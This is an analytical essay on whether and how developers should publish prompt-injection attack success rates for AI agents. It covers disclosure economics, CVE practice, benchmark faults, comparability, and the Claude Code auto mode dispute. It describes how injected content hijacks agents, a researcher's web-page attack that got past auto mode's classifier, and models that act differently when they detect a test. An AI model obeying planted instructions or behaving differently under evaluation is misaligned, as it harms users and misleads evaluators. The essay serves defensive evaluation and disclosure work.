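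An overall rate shows attackers whether a product is weak, and a breakdown by surface shows them where to start. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded far more often in browser use than in coding, so an attacker would begin with the browser. Figures with and without safeguards may help attackers even more, by showing which users to target. Auto mode stopped nearly all the browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that people who have left it off are easier targets. The attacker would still have to find those people, since the sender of an email can't normally see how the recipient has set up an agent.

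An attempt-level rate also helps attackers estimate how many tries they will need. On the benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 card, the single-attempt success rate is 0.2% against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try is equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need an average of about 500 tries against Opus 5 and 32 against GPT-5.6 Sol. A few very unlucky attackers raise those averages. Half of attackers would succeed within about 350 tries against Opus 5 and 22 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

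Suppose that each try costs 50 cents in accounts, computing and effort, and that a success brings in $100. If p is the chance that a single try succeeds, the expected cost of a success is

cost per try ÷ p

or $250 against the stronger product and about $16 against the weaker one. An attacker who knows both rates will leave the stronger product alone, so publishing a low rate may protect its users a little. An attacker who doesn't know the rates will probably waste some money on it.

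But the attacker can find out which product is weaker by trying a hundred attacks on each, for $100 in total. The chance of at least one success would be 96% against the weaker product and 18% against the stronger one. In this example, keeping the rates secret costs the attacker about as much as one successful attack brings in. A real attacker could have to spend more, because Anthropic chose the benchmark's attacks because they had worked on many models, and a beginner's own attempts would fail more often. The developer might also notice the failures and close the attacker's accounts.

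A published rate doesn't give attackers a working attack, which usually takes the most effort to develop. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes mass attackers who do a lot of work once to build an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, and then little work each time they use it. They keep using an old exploit as long as it is profitable. In about two million records of attacks on customers of the security company Symantec, attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. If injection works the same way, a published rate affects only which product an attacker targets, while a published attack saves them most of the initial work.

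Many criminals may not bother with a published rate. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap, reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords to sophisticated attacks optimised against a particular AI model. That could change as agents spread, because a simple injected instruction costs no more to send than a phishing email.

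### Would attackers just change targets?

Publishing success rates could move attackers from strong products to weak ones without changing how many attacks they make. Suppose a strong product and a weak one have equal numbers of users, and attackers make 100,000 attempts in total.

| Situation | Successes against the stronger product | Successes against the weaker product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
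| Attackers don't know the rates and split their tries evenly | 100 | 1,550 | 1,650 |
| Attackers know the rates and all choose the weaker product | 0 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Attackers can't choose, and half of the weaker product's users switch to the stronger one | 150 | 775 | 925 |
| Attackers all choose the weaker product, but its maker has halved the rate to 1.55% | 0 | 1,550 | 1,550 |

In the worst case, shown in the second row, publication nearly doubles the number of successful attacks. The harm falls entirely on people who still use the weaker product, many of whom will be consumers who have never heard of an attack success rate. This row probably exaggerates the effect, though, because it assumes that attackers did not know which product was weaker before publication.

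The third row describes an attacker who sends the same email to a million people without knowing which agent, if any, will read it. Published rates don't help this attacker choose targets, though they do help users move away from agents that are easier to attack. The rates are more useful to someone attacking a single company, because the company may have announced which agent it uses.

The last row shows how much the weaker product's maker would have to improve to offset the worst case, in which every attacker switches to that product. Cutting its rate from 3.1% to below 1.65% would leave fewer successful attacks than before publication. Anthropic's browser rate without safeguards fell by much more than that between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so an improvement of this size is possible.

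### When secrecy protects people

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which gives four cases. Disclosure mainly helps defenders in the Open Source case and mainly helps attackers in the Military case. It helps both sides a lot in the Information Sharing case and neither side much in the Public Domain case.

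Secrecy works best against a first attack and is much less useful against someone who can probe the defences easily and repeatedly. Swire's examples of such targets include firewalls and mass-market software. An agent on public sale belongs in the same category, because anyone can subscribe and practise attacking it on their own account.

How much an attacker learns from each probe also matters, and *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) identifies this as one of Swire's variables. An attacker can practise on a public browser agent from a personal account and see everything it does in response, but one who emails a bank's internal agent may get no reply and learn almost nothing. The bank therefore has a better reason than the browser agent's seller to keep its test results secret.

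The table applies Swire's two questions to prompt injection.

| What someone publishes | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate for an agent on public sale | Small, because attackers can test it themselves | Moderate: buyers can compare products, and users can restrict permissions | Open Source |
| The rate for one bank's internal agent | Larger, because outsiders can't practise on it | Small for anyone outside the bank | Military |
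| The text of an attack that still works | Large | Large for developers, smaller for users | Information Sharing |

Swire also asks who has to act on the information. Secrecy suits an army, which can identify its own defenders and order them to improve the defences. Disclosure helps more when the defenders are scattered and nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers is somewhat like the army, since it can change the agent for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it, so a public warning may be the only way to reach those users. In both cases, though, the customer decides whether to let the agent read email and make payments, and needs some information to decide well.

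Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, told Swire on a mailing list that the comparison between physical and computer security was "simply wrong". People notice when someone steals their chair, but they may not notice when someone hacks their computer. This is a good objection, and it makes the case for keeping rates secret look even weaker. If an agent's user doesn't notice failed injections, or even successful ones, attackers can probe with little risk.

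Companies also keep secrets to beat competitors, which Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats as a separate motive from security. A developer with a rate of 3.1% would lose sales to a rival with 0.2% even if no attacker ever read the figures, so outsiders should be cautious when such a developer says it is withholding the number for security.

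### How the software industry discloses flaws

After decades of argument about disclosure, the software industry has separate rules for naming, rating and explaining a flaw. It names flaws with CVE identifiers, each consisting of a year and a number. MITRE, an American nonprofit, started the CVE list in 1999 so that everyone could refer to a flaw by the same name, and has authorised hundreds of organisations to assign identifiers. Each record describes the flaw and the products it affects, but doesn't have to include a working exploit.

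Many records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score rises if an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, needs no password, or doesn't have to trick a user. It also rises with the damage an attack would do to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A score of 9 or more counts as critical.

A severity score is the closest thing in ordinary software to a published attack success rate, because it ranks weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier research in which web attackers concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, and severity alone was a poor guide to which ones. Attackers did favour flaws that were easy to exploit and gave them a lot of control. The score reflects both qualities, but attackers would care about them even if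 nobody published a score.

Explanations of flaws have caused the most trouble. In the 1990s, some researchers posted full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq because software makers had ignored their private reports. According to *Lessons learned* (Stewart and Cross, 2013), supporters of this "full disclosure" say that it lets users protect themselves and forces makers to act. Opponents say that it increases attacks, and want researchers to tell the maker first and wait for an update.

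The compromise is coordinated disclosure with a deadline, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a fixed period, whichever comes first. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google security team that looks for flaws, allows 90 days and usually gives users another 30 days to install a fix before it publishes the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero allows only seven days.

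Since July 2025, Project Zero, Google's security research team, has announced which product has a flaw and when the disclosure deadline expires within about a week of reporting the flaw to the vendor, leaving out the technical details. The team has therefore decided that it can safely tell the public that a named product has an unfixed weakness without explaining it. Publishing a high attack success rate reveals much the same thing about an AI agent.

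Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. They must warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy. They must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

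If criminals were using an injection against an agent, that could trigger these duties, provided the agent is part of a product that the Act covers. Some purely online services are not covered. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so an attack success rate could not trigger the duties. Like the other EU rules on AI agents, the Act gives authorities far more information than it gives the public.

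### What happened to attacks after disclosure

Several groups of researchers have measured attacks before and after software flaws were disclosed. In 2002 and 2003, one group recorded attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. It chose 328 flaws at random from the CVE list and counted the attacks on each one over nine separate weeks. It compared flaws that had just become public with those that were still secret, and estimated that publication added 0.11 to 0.74 attacks per computer per day, depending on the statistical method.

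The patches also gave information to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw became public with a patch, compared with 40 days without one. These estimates are rough because the honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities. They are also based on attempted attacks rather than damage.

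A much larger study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared full disclosure with telling the maker first. It used 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms, according to their article in LSE Business Review. They found that under full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached a larger share of the firms at risk, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Attacks also ended sooner, probably because defenders reacted faster and attackers moved on once an exploit stopped working.

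An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, also covered 960 clients of a security company. It found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the total number of attacks. The two papers probably share much of their data, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Neither compares disclosure with permanent secrecy, since the public eventually learned about the flaws either way.

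In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers for zero-day attacks, which use flaws that aren't yet public. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

That increase started from a very low base. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had been used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. Bilge and Dumitras also studied only flaws that attackers already knew how to exploit, with no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Still, an increase this large is hard to explain without disclosure. A few attackers had used these exploits quietly, and many more copied them once the flaws were public.

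In all of these studies, attackers learned which flaw to exploit and often received a patch or working code to study. They would learn none of that from an attack success rate. The studies are good evidence for keeping working attacks private at first, but they probably overstate how much attackers would gain if developers published only rates.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

The number of public flaws has since grown sharply. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by November 13, mostly because researchers now use AI to look for flaws. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed stable.

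Many of the roughly 99% of published flaws that go unexploited are in obscure products or would gain an attacker very little, so the figure does not show that disclosure is safe 99% of the time. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones. According to the site, the published total has grown partly because more organisations can now assign CVE identifiers, which would lower the exploited share even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

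When attackers do exploit a flaw, they usually start quickly. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Disclosure doesn't always prompt the exploitation, though. Of the 884 vulnerabilities for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in 2025, attackers had exploited 29% on or before the day the CVE appeared (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*).

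Attacks on OpenEMR, a free program for managing medical records, show that attackers can be fast and selective. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published a batch of CVEs for the program on November 8 and then set up vulnerable decoys in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day. By November 27, the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. More than 100 OpenEMR flaws became public that month, but the attackers used only six of them and two older ones. Because VulnCheck set up the decoys after publishing the CVEs, we can't tell how many attacks they would have recorded beforehand.

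AI may be making it easier for attackers to turn a hint into an exploit. Google's threat analysts counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). The analysts think attackers may be using language models to study patches and announcements. An attack success rate gives a model much less information than a patch does, but attackers could also use AI to generate injections and test them automatically. That would make probing easier and reduce whatever protection comes from keeping the rate secret.

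### When nobody can patch the flaw

Coordinated disclosure depends on the maker being able to fix the flaw. After that, the public description becomes less dangerous every day. Allodi and colleagues model the number of computers that an exploit still works on as

N × θ × e^(−λt)

where N is the number of target computers, θ is the share with the flaw, t is time and λ is the rate at which owners install the patch. They cite a study in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months. If it took exactly six months and followed this curve, the exploit would lose half of its remaining targets about every 55 days.

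A developer that runs an agent on its own servers may be able to block an attack for everyone in a day. But if the attack exploits a general weakness in how the model handles instructions, blocking one wording may leave many others that work. In that case, λ in the formula could stay close to zero for as long as the model is in use. The attack may also work on other companies' models, which the developer can't fix.

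Companies have nevertheless assigned CVEs to agent flaws. Pustozerova and colleagues list EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio (CVE-2026-21520), Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307) and a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773). EchoLeak's disclosure followed the usual order. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers so customers didn't have to install anything, and the details came out in June 2025.

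The CVE system could handle EchoLeak because it was a specific route through one product, and Microsoft could close it. Under the CVE programme's rules, flaws that a maker can fix independently get separate identifiers. Language models' general tendency to follow planted instructions has no such fix, so it doesn't fit the system well. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an agent's vulnerability can come from the way its parts interact, even when each part works as intended, and that researchers still need a way to tell whether a vulnerability generalises. An attack success rate therefore adds to a list of CVEs, which shows the routes people have found and closed, by giving some idea of how many remain.

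Security specialists disagree about whether to publish attacks that nobody can fully patch. In November 2025, Disesdi Susanna Cox argued that publishing successful prompts makes everyone less safe, because training a model to resist even 50,000 of them leaves a nearly infinite number of variations. In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler (2025) replied that defenders need to see how attacks work, that blocking 50% to 90% of them is still worthwhile, and that capable attackers can already generate their own. Miessler also says professional testers keep the prompts that worked on their customers out of their public collections.

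Cox is probably right about the exact text of an attack that works on a current product, since a developer can learn from it privately and an attacker can copy it. Miessler is more convincing about general techniques. Neither was arguing about rates, though. Because there is no patch, developers who had to wait for a complete fix before publishing a rate might never publish one, and customers would go on using the agent without knowing the risk.

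A short delay would make sense in some cases. If a developer discovers that a new feature is very easy to attack and expects to have a safeguard ready in three weeks, it could wait until then to publish that feature's attack success rate. A deadline like Project Zero's would prevent the delay from stretching to a year.

Developers should be more careful with descriptions of their test scenarios than with the overall rate. In Anthropic's computer-use test, every successful attack on Claude Opus 5 came from the same scenario, and an attacker would gain much more from a detailed description of it than from the rate. A developer could publish the number of successes in each scenario, which is enough for researchers, and leave out the descriptions until the attacks stop working.

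## Can rates be compared between products?

Two attack success rates are comparable when the same tester runs the same attacks on both products, under the same conditions, and counts successes the same way. Rates from different companies' system cards almost never meet that standard. Even when one tester compares both products, the ranking can be wrong if the attacks are too weak, the test software is faulty, or the attacks suit one product better than the other.

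### 11% or 81% for the same model

Testing with weak attacks can greatly understate an attack success rate. New attacks raised the rate CAISI measured for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%, although the model had resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor.

Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, so the attacks couldn't succeed just by exploiting quirks of the practice tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking settings, which the red-teamers hadn't designed them for.

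Suppose a rival agent had scored 20% against the older attacks. A buyer would have chosen Sonnet, at 11%, without knowing whether new attacks would raise the rival's rate to 30% or 90%. If only Anthropic had commissioned new attacks, Sonnet would have looked about four times as vulnerable as the rival only because someone had tested it harder.

The same thing happens with defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues broke published defences whose original attack success rates were mostly near zero. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* notes that Zhan and colleagues had earlier pushed the rate above 50% against eight defences for agents. Ranking such defences by their original rates would have meant comparing tiny differences that disappeared once attackers tried harder.

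Adaptive attackers make a test more realistic but its results harder to compare. They use different attacks on each product, so a higher rate may mean that the product is weaker or that its attackers were more skilled. A fixed set of attacks tests every product the same way, but a real attacker wouldn't stick to it. The best compromise is probably to keep the effort equal, for example by giving the same red-teamers the same hours and number of attempts on each product. The tester could report their results next to those from a fixed set.

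### Attacks that never reached the agent

Test software can fail without producing an error message. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Animesh Shaw audited a benchmark that had given Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, an attack success rate of 62.8% (27 of 43 scenarios). When Shaw corrected the software and ran the model again, attacks succeeded in none of the 43 scenarios.

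Much of the trouble came from how the software delivered attacks. It planted an attack only if a field describing the data source matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it loaded default content, ran the scenario as usual and counted the run as an attack. It never delivered 39 of the 43 attacks. The agent had mostly faced the same crude default attack repeatedly, while the published result seemed to cover dozens of different ones.

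The scoring was faulty too, because the software checked which tools the agent used but not what it did with them. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs this way and got an attack success rate of 21.7%. When he also checked what the agent had done with the tools, the rate for the same runs was 1.2%. The first method had counted 53 runs as hijackings even though the agent had resisted the attack.

In the corrected test, Llama opened the planted material in 41 of the 43 scenarios and finished the ordinary part of the task 72% of the time, so the attacks did reach a working agent. But the result doesn't show that Llama is safe, because Shaw's attacks were fairly subtle and didn't adapt to the model. He warns that cruder or better-optimised ones might work.

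An agent can also have a 0% attack success rate because it can't do anything. Shaw gave four models ten trivial tasks that required a tool. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of calling the tool. Such a model can't forward an inbox to an attacker or read it for its user, so Shaw classes its security as unmeasurable. Gemma 4 12B had a reputation for being unable to use tools because the old software's test environment lacked the files it needed for its tasks. It passed all ten of Shaw's tasks.

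Shaw audited only one benchmark, so the audit doesn't show how common such faults are. But CAISI also had to fix various bugs in the standard scenarios of AgentDojo, one of the most widely used benchmarks in the field, before running its own tests.

### One name for different events

Researchers also use the name "attack success rate" for different things. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 evaluations of systems in which several agents work together. Thirteen of them calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events and had different criteria for success, so their rates can't be ranked against each other.

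Suppose a tester runs ten trials on a team of five agents. In every trial the attacker's message reaches all five, one of them obeys it, and a filter then stops the stolen data from leaving the system. The tester could report any of these rates:

| What counts as one case | What counts as a success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in one trial | The agent obeys the attacker | 20% |
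| One trial | At least one agent obeys | 100% |
| One trial | Data leaves the system | 0% |

Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the name, as in "per-message" or "per-run" attack success rate, and stating exactly which event is counted. They also found that only 32 of the 44 evaluations gave information about the model, and only 18 gave the exact number of agents.

An average can also combine attacks that differ in how often they succeed and how much harm they do. CAISI's average success rate of 57% covered five harmful tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often, while large-scale theft of the user's files worked much less often. A product that usually carries out an attacker's harmless requests but never steals files could have the same average as one that does the reverse, and most buyers would much prefer the first.

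Testers also have to decide whether an attack has failed if an injected instruction makes the agent propose something dangerous but the product asks the user to approve it. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

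Suppose 20 of 100 attacks on a product end in a permission request and the other 80 fail outright. If the tester counts every request as a successful defence, the attack success rate is 0%. If users approve dangerous requests as often as the participants in this study did, it is about 17%. The study may exaggerate the problem, since participants worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. But they refused fewer dangerous commands with practice, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

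### Attacks collected on one model

Testing two products with the same attacks can favour one of them if the attacks were developed against the other. Suppose products A and B are equally secure. Out of 1,000 possible attacks, 50 work on A and 50 work on B, but only 10 work on both. A tester who searches for attacks on A and keeps those that succeed will end up with the 50 that work on A. Replaying them on both products gives a success rate of 100% for A and 20% for B, so B looks five times as safe. If the tester had searched on B instead, the result would have been reversed.

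The 95 attacks released after the Gray Swan competition are an extreme example of how the choice of attacks can skew a comparison. They worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, so using them as a benchmark would make Qwen look defenseless and every closed model look perfectly secure.

Keeping only the attacks that work on several models, as Anthropic did for its comparison with rivals, reduces this bias but introduces another. In the example, the tester would keep the ten attacks that work on both models, and A and B would correctly come out equal. But if B had another 200 weaknesses of its own, the test would still show a tie, because it measures only the weaknesses that models share. An attacker targeting one product can also use weaknesses that no other product has.

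Luck makes comparisons over time unreliable as well. Some attacks work only occasionally, so a tester who keeps every attack that succeeded once will keep some that succeeded by luck. When the tester replays them later, the success rate will fall even if the developer has changed nothing. The test would be fairer if testers collected the same number of attacks on every product, confirmed each attack on a fresh run, and reported results separately according to the product on which the attacks were collected.

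### When the model notices the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Artificial environments contain many hints, such as a mailbox with only four messages or a web address ending in ".example", which nobody can register. A model that identifies a likely test might check every document for planted instructions, which would make its measured rate lower than its rate in real use. It might also treat the attack as harmless and comply with it, which would raise the measured rate.

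There is little direct evidence about which effect is stronger for prompt injection. If the effect were the same for every model, it would not change their ranking. But suppose two agents would each fall for 4% of attacks in real use, and one of them recognises half of the test scenarios as tests and resists every attack in that half. It would score 2% and look twice as safe as the other. A tester could check for this by planting the same injections in an obviously artificial environment and in a realistic copy of a working environment, then comparing the two rates for each model.

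### Claude Code's auto mode

Several of these problems arose together in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic changed how Claude Code asks for permission. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic announced on August 7 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August 14.

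Part of Anthropic's evidence was a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Product and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% for each model |
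| Claude Code with permission checks off, average for Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% |
| OpenAI's Codex in Auto-review mode, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's Codex in Full Access mode, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The test compares products better than system cards do, because an outside company ran the same scenarios on both. Anthropic disclosed several limitations. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the attacks were written for the models in the table. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also since released a new version of Auto-review that might have changed its result.

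Using Opus 4.7 could bias the comparison in either direction. Newer Claude models may share some of its weaknesses, which would make them look worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic may have fixed those weaknesses when training them, which would make them look better.

The test also provided little evidence about how much auto mode helps. An average of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if it covers the same three models. Almost no attacks succeeded with the permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Attacks that often succeeded against the unprotected agent would have shown its effect much more clearly.

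Willison (2026) wrote on August 8 that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack involving a malicious software package and said he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it.

Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), published a successful attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* reports that a request to summarise a web page could end with an attacker's code running on the user's computer. Rehberger tried three variants five times each. They succeeded three, three and four times (60%, 60% and 80%), according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

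The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger as calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". If the three variants are treated as one attack, ten successes in 15 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 85%. Even the low end is about a hundred times the highest rate a reader would have expected from the 720 attempts.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

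If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − p)^720. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^720 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.415%

The bounds on Anthropic's browser results use the "rule of three", which here gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.417%. A true rate of 0.4% would therefore be compatible with the zero that Anthropic reported.

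But as in the browser test, repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting each scenario once gives 3 ÷ 72, or about 4.2%.

The comparison with Codex has the same weakness. Codex's rate of 5.83% is 42 successes in 720 attempts, which could have come from 42 different scenarios or from as few as five. If attacks succeeded in 42 scenarios against Codex and in none against Claude Code, chance could not explain the difference. If they succeeded in only five against Codex and none against Claude Code, two equally secure products would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. Readers need the results for each scenario to know how strong the evidence is.

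Neither bound covers Rehberger's attack, because both hold only if future attacks resemble those in the test. If his attack had been a typical one with a true success rate of 0.4%, the chance of three or more successes in five attempts would have been less than one in a million. A better explanation is that it was a different kind of attack. Running the same 72 scenarios more times would have lowered the bound without making it more relevant to his attack.

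The mix of attacks matters far more than the bound. Suppose 99% of attacks are like those in the Trajectory Labs test and never succeed, while 1% are like Rehberger's and succeed two-thirds of the time. The overall rate is then about 0.7%, already above the 0.4% bound. An attacker who knows about Rehberger's method will use it in more than 1% of attempts, so their success rate will be higher still.

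His figure is also affected by selection, because he looked for an attack that worked and then measured it, while Trajectory Labs measured an average over scenarios it had prepared in advance. He tested only Claude Code, so his result doesn't show that Codex is safer, and Crosley argues that other coding agents could be vulnerable in the same way. Both the 0% and the 60–80% can be correct because they measure different things. The commissioned test shows that attacks written for an older model rarely work on the new ones, and Rehberger's shows that a skilled person who studies the product can still find an attack that works.

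His attack may not even belong in a rate for prompt injection. On August 30, Willison (2026) agreed with a commenter that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. It had taken reasonable steps in an environment that someone had arranged to make those steps dangerous. Willison prefers to call this a "confused environment attack". Under a strict definition, Anthropic's rate for prompt injection could stay at zero while the attacker took over the computer. Users care about the outcome, so a test should define success by what happens to them as well as by the attacker's method.

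Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, quoted by The Next Web, auto mode is "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier ...". According to Crosley, Anthropic holds that real protection comes from isolating the agent and restricting its network connections. Rehberger thinks this clashes with advertising a rate of 0.00%. Crosley finds Anthropic's answer honest, but says the company should never have marketed the number as a property of the product.

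Crosley's criticism seems fair. Anthropic's article said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and explained where the attacks came from, but people tend to repeat a rate of zero without such qualifications. Anthropic has since reduced what auto mode approves by itself, in a release on September 1. Crosley points out that we can't tell from the release notes whether this change would have stopped Rehberger, so the two published rates may not describe the current version.

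### Refusals and false alarms

In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison pointed to this as a case where the safety mechanism added to the harm. An attack success rate doesn't measure how often a safeguard blocks something useful, and an agent that refuses every request will score 0%, the best possible result.

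Auto mode's classifier has several published error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for production use, in which the classifier missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 0.4% of legitimate ones. The miss rate was considerably higher in the paper's own tests, which used cases where the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission weren't, partly because the classifier didn't monitor some file edits. In the study with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. When Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, the miss rate was 12% before Anthropic improved the classifier and 7% afterwards.

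These figures measure how often the classifier misses a dangerous action. An attacker must also get the model to attempt that action, so the figures are compatible with a 0% attack success rate. But a buyer could easily compare one company's 7% with another's 5.83% and conclude that the two were about equally secure.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most alarms can be false if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. With the production figures, the classifier would stop about eight harmful actions and 40 legitimate ones, so five out of six alarms would be false. Users who get tired of false alarms may turn the protection off. Anthropic reports that people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

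The rate that users face depends on how many of them turn the protection off. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate was 5.83% in Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. If a quarter of Codex sessions used full access, the average would be about 9.1%. A product with a slightly higher rate but fewer interruptions might protect its users better if more of them left the protection on.

Shaw measured both sides for GPT-5.6 Terra, using 43 attack scenarios and 52 ordinary tasks.

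| Protection | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval | Ordinary tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.4% to 12.1% | 7.7% |
| Agent gets only the tools its task seems to need | 0% | 0% to 8.2% | 5.8% |
| A second model judges each action | 2.3% | 0.4% to 12.1% | 11.5% |

Restricting the tools stopped the only successful attack and didn't interfere with ordinary work, so it appears to be the best choice. The second model appears useless. Another run could produce a different ranking, though, because the attack success rates differ by a single attack and the completion rates by one to three tasks. Shaw calculates that a tester would need 62 attack scenarios per product to have a good chance of detecting even a fall from 60% to 35%. Detecting smaller differences between well-protected products would take many more.

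Some testers combine security and usefulness in one score. Shaw describes balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of attacks that fail and the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. An agent that refuses everything scores 50 because it stops all attacks but completes no tasks, and so does an agent that obeys every attacker but completes all its tasks. A hospital and a student might value those two agents differently, so developers should publish both percentages.

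### What a standard report would contain

The table sets out what a developer could report, with the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode as an example.

| What to report | Why it matters | What Anthropic's article gave |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, model, tools and settings | Products change every few weeks | Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, with the models' reasoning settings |
| Who ran the test and who paid | A developer can choose a friendly tester | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic |
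| Source of the attacks, and the effort spent adapting them | Weak or badly matched attacks produce low rates | Optimised against Opus 4.7, and new to every model tested |
| Share of attacks that reached the agent | Undelivered attacks distort the rate | Nothing |
| The event that counts as a success, and how permission requests count | The same run can be a success or a failure | Examples of serious harm, but no rule for permission requests |
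| Successes and attempts for each scenario, with a confidence interval | Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent | Overall percentages and the number of runs |
| Results with and without safeguards, and how many users leave them on | Buyers need the rate for the settings they will use | Both results, and some figures on how people use Claude Code |
| Ordinary tasks completed, false alarms and permission requests per task | An agent that refuses everything scores 0% | Nothing from the same test |
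| Successful attacks from outside the test | A low average can hide one that works reliably | Apollo Research's results, but Rehberger's attack came later |

Anthropic's article did better than most on this list, and its largest gaps would have taken little extra work to fill. Trajectory Labs presumably knows how many scenarios broke in each product and could have run a few dozen ordinary tasks at the same time.

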